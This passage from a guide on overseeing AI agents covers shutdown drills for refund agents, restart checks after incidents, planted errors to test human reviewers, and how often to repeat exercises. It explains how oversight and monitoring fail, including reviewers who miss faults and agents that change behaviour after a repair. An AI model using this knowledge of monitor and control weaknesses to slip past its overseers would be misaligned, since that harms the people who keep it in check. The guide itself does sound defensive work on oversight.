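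A serious weakness of the copy is that it includes only what its builders know about. If an employee connected an agent to the company's mailing system and told nobody, the connection will be missing from both the copy and the list of things to stop. A drill on the production system might expose the connection, because it exists there.

Some AI systems are too risky to interrupt for a drill. A hospital should not switch off a tool that doctors are using on patients. It can learn a good deal by running the drill on a copy and then actually revoking one idle agent's access. For the refund agents, the risk is small and the company can estimate whether it is worth taking. Suppose a production drill costs £3,000 in staff time and delayed refunds. The company thinks there is a 10% chance each year of an incident in which a failed stop would cost £200,000, so the expected loss is £20,000 a year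 if the stop doesn't work. If a drill's benefit lasts a year, it pays for itself when it has more than a 15% chance of finding and fixing a fault that would have made the stop fail. The chance is probably higher than that for a first production drill, because people forget many connections. The case for a drill is weaker if the system has just passed one.

It is sensible to stop a copy of the system first, then one small group of agents in production, and then everything that would have to stop together. Under Tsipursky's proposal, a successful drill justifies carefully expanding the agents' access, and any failure has to be repaired first. That gives managers who want more capable agents a reason to support the drills.

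### When people mistake an exercise for reality

The standard warning about realistic exercises is the false alarm of November 1979, when American aircraft took off in response to a recorded attack scenario. According to Eurasia Review, which draws on a US diplomatic report from the time, commanders recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. Exercise data had not been kept separate from real warnings, but the checks on the warning worked.

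An AI drill could go wrong in a similar way on a smaller scale. A simulated notice may reach a real supplier, or a made-up refund may reach a real bank. The article suggests several safeguards for military exercises that fit a company's drill well:

- **Labels that last.** The exercise label should survive every summary, export and stored record. If a report has lost it, staff should confirm the event independently before anyone acts on it.
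- **Credentials that expire.** Accounts created for the drill should work only on named systems and stop working when it ends. Writing "exercise only" in an agent's instructions does not restrict what it can do.
- **A separate decision.** Nothing produced in an exercise should lead to real action until a person with the authority decides that it should.

Organisers also need their own channel, such as a phone line, that the scenario does not affect. They can use it to say the abort word and to check whether a surprising event belongs to the drill. An engineer may also mistake a real alert for part of the drill, so one organiser should watch the real alerts throughout and have no other job.

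Outsiders can also mistake a drill for an attack. During Able Archer, a NATO command exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures, and a later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack. A cloud provider that sees a customer revoke dozens of credentials within a minute during a drill may suspect a break-in and lock the account. The customer can prevent this by calling the provider the day before.

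The article recommends deliberately breaking the safeguards to test them. Organisers could remove the label from one invented report and record whether anyone acts on it, or send a simulated order towards a protected system to see what blocks it. They should try this in a test copy first.

### Deciding on the restart

The drill is not over until the agents are working again, and an authority holder should make that decision as she would after an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA want drills to cover recovery as well as detection, response and reporting, and their voluntary practices include specific checks before agents resume. According to National Law Review, the operator should:

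- rebuild the system from versions known to be sound, including the model's weights, the harness and the settings of its tools
- repair or report any weakness that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions
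- record the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the organisation accepts, and prepare an after-action report

If the incident happened during a model's training, the agencies also want a recovery that doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later. If the developer just resumes the run, the model might learn from the episode that caused the stop.

Some of these checks need a fault to examine, so after a drill on a healthy system, staff can practise them on an invented one. The organisers might announce that an agent issued 40 refunds nobody had requested, give the team a made-up record of the agent's actions and ask them to show that the monitor would now catch the error. TechRadar adds that customers should do their own replay and review every permission again before accepting a supplier's claim that a model is fixed.

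A successful replay shows only that the monitor recognises one recorded sequence. The agent may do something different next time, as OpenAI's agents did after the July repair. The authority holder should ask what else the testers tried and bring the agents back a few at a time.

Restarting can also cause errors. While the refund agents were off for two hours, the clerks paid 48 customers by hand. If nobody removes those requests from the queue, the agents will pay all 48 again when they restart. Staff may also reissue credentials in a hurry and give the agents wider access than they had before. Before the first agent starts, someone should count the requests in the queue and compare the new permissions with the old ones.

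## Planted errors that test the people who review an AI system's work

A live drill begins with a real or made-up alarm, but reviewers, the staff who approve or reject an AI system's output item by item, usually get no alarm. Suppose the refund company lets its agents pay small refunds themselves but requires a clerk to approve anything above £200. The clerk checks 100 proposals a day, and almost all of them are correct. The company wants to know whether she would notice one that isn't. She would look harder if it announced an exercise, so it can instead test her with planted errors, which are known faults that managers put into her normal stream of work.

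### Why checking gets worse

People who review a reliable system miss faults for at least two reasons. One is automation complacency, which means they check less. The other is the low-prevalence effect, which means they are more likely to overlook a fault when such faults are rare, even if they are looking for it.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described their results as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine failed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some people, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes,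 people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was.

A clerk who approves refunds between phone calls is therefore probably at greater risk than one who does nothing else. People who oversee AI agents often have other work too. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes, a user has to pursue her own goal with the agent while judging whether each of its steps is safe. Repeated requests for approval can cause "approval fatigue", in which she stops paying close attention to what she approves.

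The low-prevalence effect got its name from laboratory searches. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects in images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as summarized in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in radiologists' everyday work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half showing a cancer and half normal, into the workload of 14 hospital radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing they were in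 a study, and missed 12% of the cancers.

All six later readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, so the cancers could be seen. The comparison is imperfect, since a laboratory differs from a clinic in more than the number of cancers. But motivation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real. The refund company would similarly overestimate how well its clerks catch errors if it tested them in a classroom with a stack of cases, half of them faulty.

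### People who check AI agents

Looking for a tumour is different from reading a refund claim or a piece of code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on AI. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

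Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor substitute for testing them. The time they took was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

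An obvious failure seems to restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true difference may be much smaller.

Reviewers can also have too much to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that referring more of an agent's actions to her can make the outcome less safe. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it is a reason to be cautious about having staff check more in response to missed faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that review can become reflexive long before any particular failure gets through. Meanwhile, the company would see a normal number of approvals and no complaints.

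AI companies have started to test their automated monitors with planted faults. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who work behind those monitors. They propose one, using faults such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. As precedents, they cite American clinical laboratories, which must process, alongside real patients' samples, some whose known results are withheld from them, and airports, which test their X-ray screeners.

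### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Threat image projection, used in airport baggage screening, is the closest established equivalent to planting errors in AI review. While a screener examines passengers' baggage, software occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. If she reports the threat, the machine immediately displays a message that it was fictional. The system records her hit rate, the share of fictional threats that she detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

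*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at a European airport. The screeners may have been good, or the images may have been easy. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the ratings suggest that 34% looked wrong. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, but a screener who has learned to spot bad editing will score higher than her ability to detect real threats warrants.

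Real threats are so rare that it is harder to establish whether the fictional ones help screeners find them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials among these, each with a T and immediate feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials and raised no more false alarms. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O. When all the extra trials contained a T, they got no better at finding an O. By analogy, practice on fictional guns may not help screeners detect bombs.

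*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that professional screeners are subject to the low-prevalence effect too. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they did better on that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

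### Planting errors in AI review

The best planted errors are based on faults that the AI system has really produced. The refund company's records might show that its agents have paid a claim twice, or accepted a receipt for a different order. Somebody takes a completed, correct case, changes the customer's details and inserts one such fault. Colleagues should then check that it really is a fault. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can detect flaws in machine-learning experiments, shows a good way to do this. Human experts compare the original design with the altered one and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge it valid, ambiguous or invalid. The company should discard any fault its own experts find ambiguous, because a clerk who approves it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

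The planted errors should be of several types, because Becker's students improved only on the targets they had practised. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game with 78 illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the rarest. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a missing receipt. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. Together the systems found 93, and all seven that they missed were deletions. People may not share this weakness, but they too have nothing to notice on the screen when a document is missing.

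Next the company chooses how often to plant errors. One in every 200 reviews is rare enough that clerks will not expect one at any given moment. The intervals should be random, because clerks would soon notice if the fake claim always arrived on a Monday. If an automated monitor screens the work first, the company also has to decide whether to plant errors before or after it. Errors planted before the monitor test the whole chain, but if the monitor catches 190 out of 200, the clerks will see only ten, which is too few to judge them by. To test the clerks, the company should plant errors after the monitor.

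A planted error must be harmless even if everybody misses it. Evans and colleagues gave their mammograms fictitious names and numbers, and blocked them from any official interpretation. The refund company needs a similar block in its payment system, so that it pays out no money when a fake refund is approved, and it should test the block before relying on it. A software firm should keep a planted backdoor in a copy of the code that cannot reach customers. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted cases, so that the company can leave them out of its accounts and any data used to train the agents.

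The clerk should hear the result as soon as she decides. If she rejected the refund, this saves her from investigating a customer who doesn't exist. If she approved it, she can review the case while she still remembers why it seemed fine. Evans and colleagues revealed a test case only to radiologists who tried to report something abnormal. That was enough for measurement, but radiologists who missed a cancer didn't find out at the time. In the coding study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group that didn't see its results.

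Giving clerks feedback on every ordinary case, as well as on planted errors, could make them worse at catching errors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which feedback on each decision made people more reluctant to report a rare target. Most of that feedback confirmed that no target was there. Feedback on planted errors alone tends to give people the impression that errors are common.

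### Why false alarms count too

Managers can't rely on the airport hit rate alone, because a clerk who rejects every refund would catch every fault and still be useless to the company. The company also needs to record false alarms, meaning sound cases that a clerk rejects. It can plant cases that it knows to be sound, as Evans and colleagues did, or have a second person recheck a sample of real rejections.

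The invented results below are for three clerks who each received 20 planted errors and 200 cases known to be sound.

| Clerk | Planted errors rejected | Sound cases rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 2.7 |
| B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.4 |
| C | 20 of 20 (100%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell faulty cases from sound ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence she wants before she rejects one (her criterion). The formula for sensitivity is

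*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. For clerk A this is 0.84 − (−1.88), or about 2.7. Clerk C scores zero because she treats faulty and sound cases alike. Clerks A and B catch the same number of errors, but B needs help telling the two kinds of case apart. If a clerk has good sensitivity and still misses many errors, she may only need to hear that the company would rather she rejected more.

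When faults are rare, even a good reviewer's rejections will mostly be false alarms. If one real proposal in 200 is faulty, 20,000 proposals will include 100 faulty ones. Clerk A would correctly reject 80 of those and wrongly reject about 600 sound proposals. A manager who sees only the complaints about those 600 may press her to approve more, and she will then miss more faults. A manager who also knows about the 80 faults she caught can weigh the harm from wrong rejections against the harm from missed faults.

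### How many planted errors are enough

Clerk A caught 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so she may be mediocre or excellent. Planting ten times as many errors would narrow the interval considerably, but it would take a long time at a rate of one per 200 reviews.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Reviews needed | Time for one clerk at 100 reviews a day |
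|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 (80%) | About 56–94% | 4,000 | 40 working days |
| 200 | 160 (80%) | About 74–85% | 40,000 | 400 working days |

Four hundred working days is nearly two years, and the agents and refund rules will probably have changed by then. The intervals also assume that every planted error is equally hard to catch. In the coding study, the share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a clerk could get a low score just because she received harder cases.

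A small team therefore shouldn't use planted errors to rank its members. If the pass mark were 15 out of 20, a clerk who catches 80% of such errors on average would fail about one time in five, and one who catches only 60% would pass about one time in eight. The company would send some of its better clerks for remedial training and miss some weaker ones who need it.

Pooling the results works better. Five clerks would complete 40,000 reviews in 80 working days, enough to give the company a usable figure for the team. Even a small sample can show that the team is missing most errors. If it catches only four of its first 20 planted errors, the upper end of the interval is about 44%, and the company needn't wait for the other 180. The company can also learn from a single miss by asking the clerk what she looked at. It may find that her screen doesn't show the date of the earlier refund.

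Planting enough errors takes even longer when reviewers see few records. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI activity a week, from roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. At one planted error per 200 reviews, it would take 800 weeks, or more than 15 years, to plant 200 errors. At one in ten, it would take 40 weeks. The higher rate may be acceptable there, because the monitors have already picked out suspicious records and the reviewers presumably expect to find problems.

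Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals, such as one to deploy a model, among those that senior people must authorise, and counting how many of the planted ones they override. A committee that makes a dozen such decisions a year will see too few planted proposals for that percentage to be meaningful. For such a committee, a planted proposal is more like an unannounced tabletop exercise, and the company should study how the members reasoned.

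### Objections to planting errors

Staff may resent managers who secretly plant errors in their work. The company can avoid most of the deception by telling clerks that it plants errors, roughly how often, and what it does with the results. Only the individual cases have to stay secret. In the study by Evans and colleagues, all 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. Managers should also promise not to discipline anyone over a score, because each score is based on too few cases to justify it and a frightened clerk can protect herself by rejecting anything doubtful. A clerk might also dismiss a real fraud as a test, so the rule must be to treat every fault as real until the system identifies it as planted.

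Planting errors also raises the apparent fault rate, which can change how people review. A company might welcome that if clerks found more faults with no drawback, as the students did in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, but other researchers have found that false alarms rise too. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, openly added targets to a simulated mammogram search, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, volunteers found more targets than under a scheme with two readers for each image, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (their ability to tell images with targets from those without) was about the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a similar trade-off in earlier work, in which several remedies were tested and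 only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. False alarms also rose when targets appeared in 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010).

All of these rates are far above one in 200. Even in Becker's first experiment, the extra trials made up a sixth of the total. Errors planted at a low rate will probably measure the clerks' attention without improving it much, and a rate high enough to improve it would have them spend a good part of the day on fictitious refunds. The benefit might not last either, since Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials. For most companies, a low rate with prompt feedback seems the better choice. The results are still likely to overstate the clerks' attention somewhat because, as Pistillo and colleagues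 warn, reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

The most serious objection is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. Airports have had this problem with planted guns, even though guns look much the same from year to year. Any update to an AI system can introduce a new kind of fault that no one yet knows to plant. Litvak acknowledges that no one knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers.

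A company can check its planted errors against the real ones people find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in their systems' output and whether people found it during review, after review or only once the output was in use. If the refund clerks catch 90% of the planted errors but customers and auditors find most of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy or of the wrong kind. The company should build the next set from the real errors its clerks missed. Records of real errors cannot replace planted ones, because they leave out every error nobody has found.

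## How often to repeat the exercises

An organisation can plant errors all year, but drills and tabletop exercises take people away from other work, so it has to decide how often to repeat them. The main measurements of how fast people lose trained skills come from laboratories, resuscitation training and aviation, so any interval for people who oversee AI is an inference from other fields. The evidence favours a few minutes of individual practice about once a month and larger exercises less often, plus an extra exercise whenever the AI system or the people in charge of it change.

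### How fast trained skills fade

Skill decay is the loss of a trained ability during a period without use. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and tested them again. They expressed the loss in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person does worse than about 84% of people did straight after training.

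People lost no skill after gaps of less than a day and about 1.3 standard deviations after more than a year, but the loss did not grow steadily in between. It averaged 1.5 after gaps of 8 to 14 days and 0.65 after gaps of 29 to 90 days. A longer gap should not restore a skill, so studies with different gaps probably also tested different tasks. The figures can't be used to set a drill interval, both for this reason and because only three of the results came from gaps of more than a year and 88% came from laboratory studies.

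People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15), than on physical ones (0.75). An engineer may therefore remember how to operate the pause control for longer than how to interpret an alert. People also lost about 0.9 when the later test matched the conditions of their training and about 2.1 when it did not. Only four results support the second figure, but it is a reason for staff to practise on the console they would use in an emergency.

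*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear link between the loss and the time without practice.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) comes closest to giving a rate of skill loss. It drew on 1,344 results from 457 reports and treated time as a continuous variable. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when they measured speed. The analysis covered only skills that involve movement, so it applies better to operating a console than to deciding whether to stop a training run. If decision-making skills fade faster, as Arthur and colleagues' comparison suggests, 6.5 months is probably too long between exercises for the people who make those decisions.

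### Resuscitation practice at different intervals

Hospitals have a similar problem to AI companies, because many of their staff rarely have to resuscitate anyone but must do it correctly and at once. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) reports a randomised trial in which 167 participants practised chest compressions on a manikin every one, three, six or twelve months for a year. Each session had up to three two-minute attempts, with coaching and feedback on a screen. The researchers then counted how many people could perform excellent compressions, meaning that at least 90% had the right depth and rate and let the chest recoil fully.

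| Practice interval | Share performing excellently after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly best, though four in ten people who practised monthly still fell short. The monthly group also had about three times as many sessions as the quarterly group, so we cannot tell from the trial how much of its advantage came from shorter gaps and how much from extra practice. An organisation that chooses a shorter interval gets both, so the distinction matters less for setting a schedule than for understanding how people learn.

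The difference between three and six months was small. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) found no difference between those two intervals and suggested that six months may be enough. Together, the two studies suggest that an employer who can't manage monthly CPR practice may gain little by holding it every three months instead of every six.

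The right interval also depends heavily on the standard people must meet. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* describes a study of 205 medical students whose average retention was 90% one month after training, 74% after 18 months and 62% after 30 months. Anyone satisfied with 70% could wait 18 to 24 months before retraining them, as some researchers have suggested. One can therefore defend an interval of either one month or two years for much the same skill, so an organisation should set its pass mark before choosing an interval.

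*Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a review, found that spaced practice generally worked better than a single session, but that many studies followed people only briefly and several had a moderate to high risk of bias. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of research on resuscitating children, found no strong evidence for an ideal schedule, though as little as two minutes of practice a month might help people keep the skill.

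Hospitals have traditionally sent staff on a course every couple of years. The American Heart Association instead promotes a programme of short workplace sessions every quarter. The trial supports shorter gaps in general, but it gives no particular reason to choose a quarter. That interval was probably chosen partly for convenience.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Chest compressions are a physical routine, but an authority holder mostly has to work out what is happening. That is closer to what airline pilots do when their automation fails.

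*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator study of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. With various automatic systems switched off, the pilots could still scan their instruments and steer by hand reasonably well, although most rarely practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer switched off.

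The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. The researchers also made some instruments fail after disabling the system that normally announces such failures. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. An engineer who sees "paused" on her console and doesn't check the payment log would make a similar mistake.

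Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, an organisation that repeats one scenario every month may leave its staff no better prepared for a new fault.

The study did not measure these pilots before they relied on automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' manual control held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

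American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight, but without passengers. For flying by instruments, which is more mentally demanding, the limit is six months. Research explains why the limit for instrument flying is shorter, but not why it is six months, since the pilots in the experiment had already lost a good deal of skill after four. Six months looks like a convention that research has influenced. OpenAI's former recommendation of a yearly safety drill had even less support, because the company gave reasons for holding drills but none for the interval.

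### Doctors who work with AI

People may also lose a skill while still doing the job if an AI system does the difficult part for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the tool was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence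 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they had not assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

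A larger study in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

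Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Relying on AI might therefore make people less attentive for a while without permanently damaging their skill. The studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian one left out small polyps, which may be the ones that inattentive doctors miss. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study might not have detected a modest effect.

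van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less may be giving their attention to other parts, which need not be harmful. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

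For AI oversight, the Polish result is most relevant to staff who do the same work as the AI, such as clerks who decide refunds. It is weak evidence for any particular interval between exercises. Still, three months of part-time AI use is a short period, and an hour of unaided work each month adds little to their workload when that work needs doing anyway.

### From a forgetting rate to an interval

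Suppose that 90% of on-call engineers can stop the refund agents correctly just after a drill, and that 60% can do so six months later. The company wants the share never to fall below 75%. If the share falls exponentially, then after *t* months it is

*p*(*t*) = 0.9 × *e*^(−*kt*).

The fall from 90% to 60% in six months gives *k* = ln(0.9 / 0.6) / 6, or about 0.068 a month. The share falls to 75% when *t* = ln(0.9 / 0.75) / *k*, or about 2.7 months, so the company would need a drill slightly more often than once a quarter.

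An incident can happen at any point between drills, so the average share matters as well as the lowest. The table uses the same assumptions, plus the assumption that each drill brings the share back to 90%.

| Interval | Drills a year | Share just before the next drill | Average share over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 months | 4 | 73% | 81% |
| 6 months | 2 | 60% | 74% |
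| 12 months | 1 | 40% | 62% |

Moving from one drill a year to two raises the average by 12 points, while moving from four to twelve raises it by about 6. The eight extra drills may still be worthwhile if each takes one engineer ten minutes, but not if each takes eight people an afternoon.

The result depends on invented inputs. If the fall from 90% to 60% took a year instead of six months, the share would reach 75% after 5.4 months. The exponential curve may also overstate forgetting over long periods, because it keeps falling towards zero, whereas the medical students' retention levelled off at around 60%. Repeated practice probably slows forgetting too, but few drills will bring everyone back to the same standard.

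The interval in this calculation is the time between one person's drills, which can be much longer than the time between the organisation's drills. If the company holds a drill every quarter and its six on-call engineers take turns responding, each engineer practises only once every 18 months. On the assumptions above, only 27% of them would be able to stop the agents correctly by then, even though the company's records would show a drill every quarter.

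Having a second engineer on call can raise the chance of a correct stop, as more practice can. If each engineer has a 60% chance of getting it right and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. But two engineers who learned from the same outdated instructions will probably make the same mistake.

A company can replace the invented inputs with its own results. It should score each engineer's first attempt, before any coaching, because *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that researchers can confuse what people remember with what they relearn during the test. It could have three engineers practise every month and three every two months, and compare them after a year. A group of six would reveal a large difference but not a small one. A more elaborate approach is to set an interval for each person. In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention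 and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues tested this with nursing students, some of whom practised at intervals set by software that predicts performance.

### Losing people as well as skills

Practice does not help an organisation if the people who practised have left. Suppose a company has five authority holders, each with a 25% chance of leaving the role within a year. If the risk is constant and they leave independently, the chance that all five are still in the role after *t* years is 0.75^(5*t*).

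| Time since the last exercise | Chance that all five remain |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 70% |
| 6 months | 49% |
| 12 months | 24% |

After six months, there is about an even chance that at least one of the five authority holders has left. With a yearly exercise, the chance that at least one leaves before the next exercise is roughly three in four, and a replacement would wait six months on average for a first practice. A quarterly exercise would shorten the average wait to six weeks, but the company could remove it altogether by having each new authority holder practise before joining the rota.

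The assumption that departures are independent probably does not fully hold, because a reorganisation may move three authority holders in one week. Even with independent departures, there is a 37% chance that two or more of the five leave within a year. When that happens, individual practice cannot fully replace a joint exercise, because the new people have never had to reach a decision with the others.

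### A schedule

Skills that people forget quickly and can practise easily need frequent exercises, while exercises that disrupt a service have to be rarer. The schedule below is for the refund company, which has five authority holders, six on-call engineers and three clerks. The intervals are judgements based on the evidence above, and have not been measured to be the best ones. The hours are estimates and include preparation.

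| Exercise | Interval | Main reason for the interval | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each engineer reads an unfamiliar alert and, if it warrants a stop, pauses a test agent (10 minutes) | Monthly | Interpretation fades within months, and short practice is cheap | 12 |
| Each clerk decides refunds without the AI (1 hour) | Monthly | Unaided skill may weaken during routine AI use | 36 |
| Somebody rings each authority holder without warning (5 minutes) | Every 3 months | Phone numbers, deputies and working hours change | 2 |
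| A team carries out a stand-down drill on a test copy | Every 3 months | Agents and their connections change | 72 |
| Authority holders do a tabletop exercise | Every 6 months | About half the time, one of the five has left | 56 |
| A team carries out a stand-down drill in production | Yearly | It finds faults that a copy misses, but disrupts the service | 56 |

The monthly practice needs a new alert each time, and some alerts should be harmless, so that engineers have to decide whether to pause the agent. The engineer who has gone longest without a quarterly drill should respond to the next one. If an authority holder misses a tabletop exercise, she should do a shorter one on her own within a few weeks, or she will go a year between exercises.

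Organisations will need different intervals. A software firm whose agents can change live code might hold production drills every six months, while a library that uses a model to recommend books might need only the phone calls and one tabletop exercise a year. An organisation should shorten an interval when people fail but be slow to lengthen one when they pass, because a team with a 75% chance of passing any one drill will pass two in a row more than half the time.

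A calendar cannot keep up with a system that changes between exercises. Some events should therefore trigger an exercise of their own.

| Event | What to practise | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | A stop on a test copy, and the review of errors typical of the new model | Before the model handles customers' work |
| New tools or permissions | Revoking the new access and stopping any action already on its way | Before the agents can use them in production |
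| A new authority holder | Answering a call, making a decision and ordering a stop on a test copy | Before her name goes on the rota |
| An incident or near-miss | The step that went wrong, with different details | After the repair and, if possible, before the restart |

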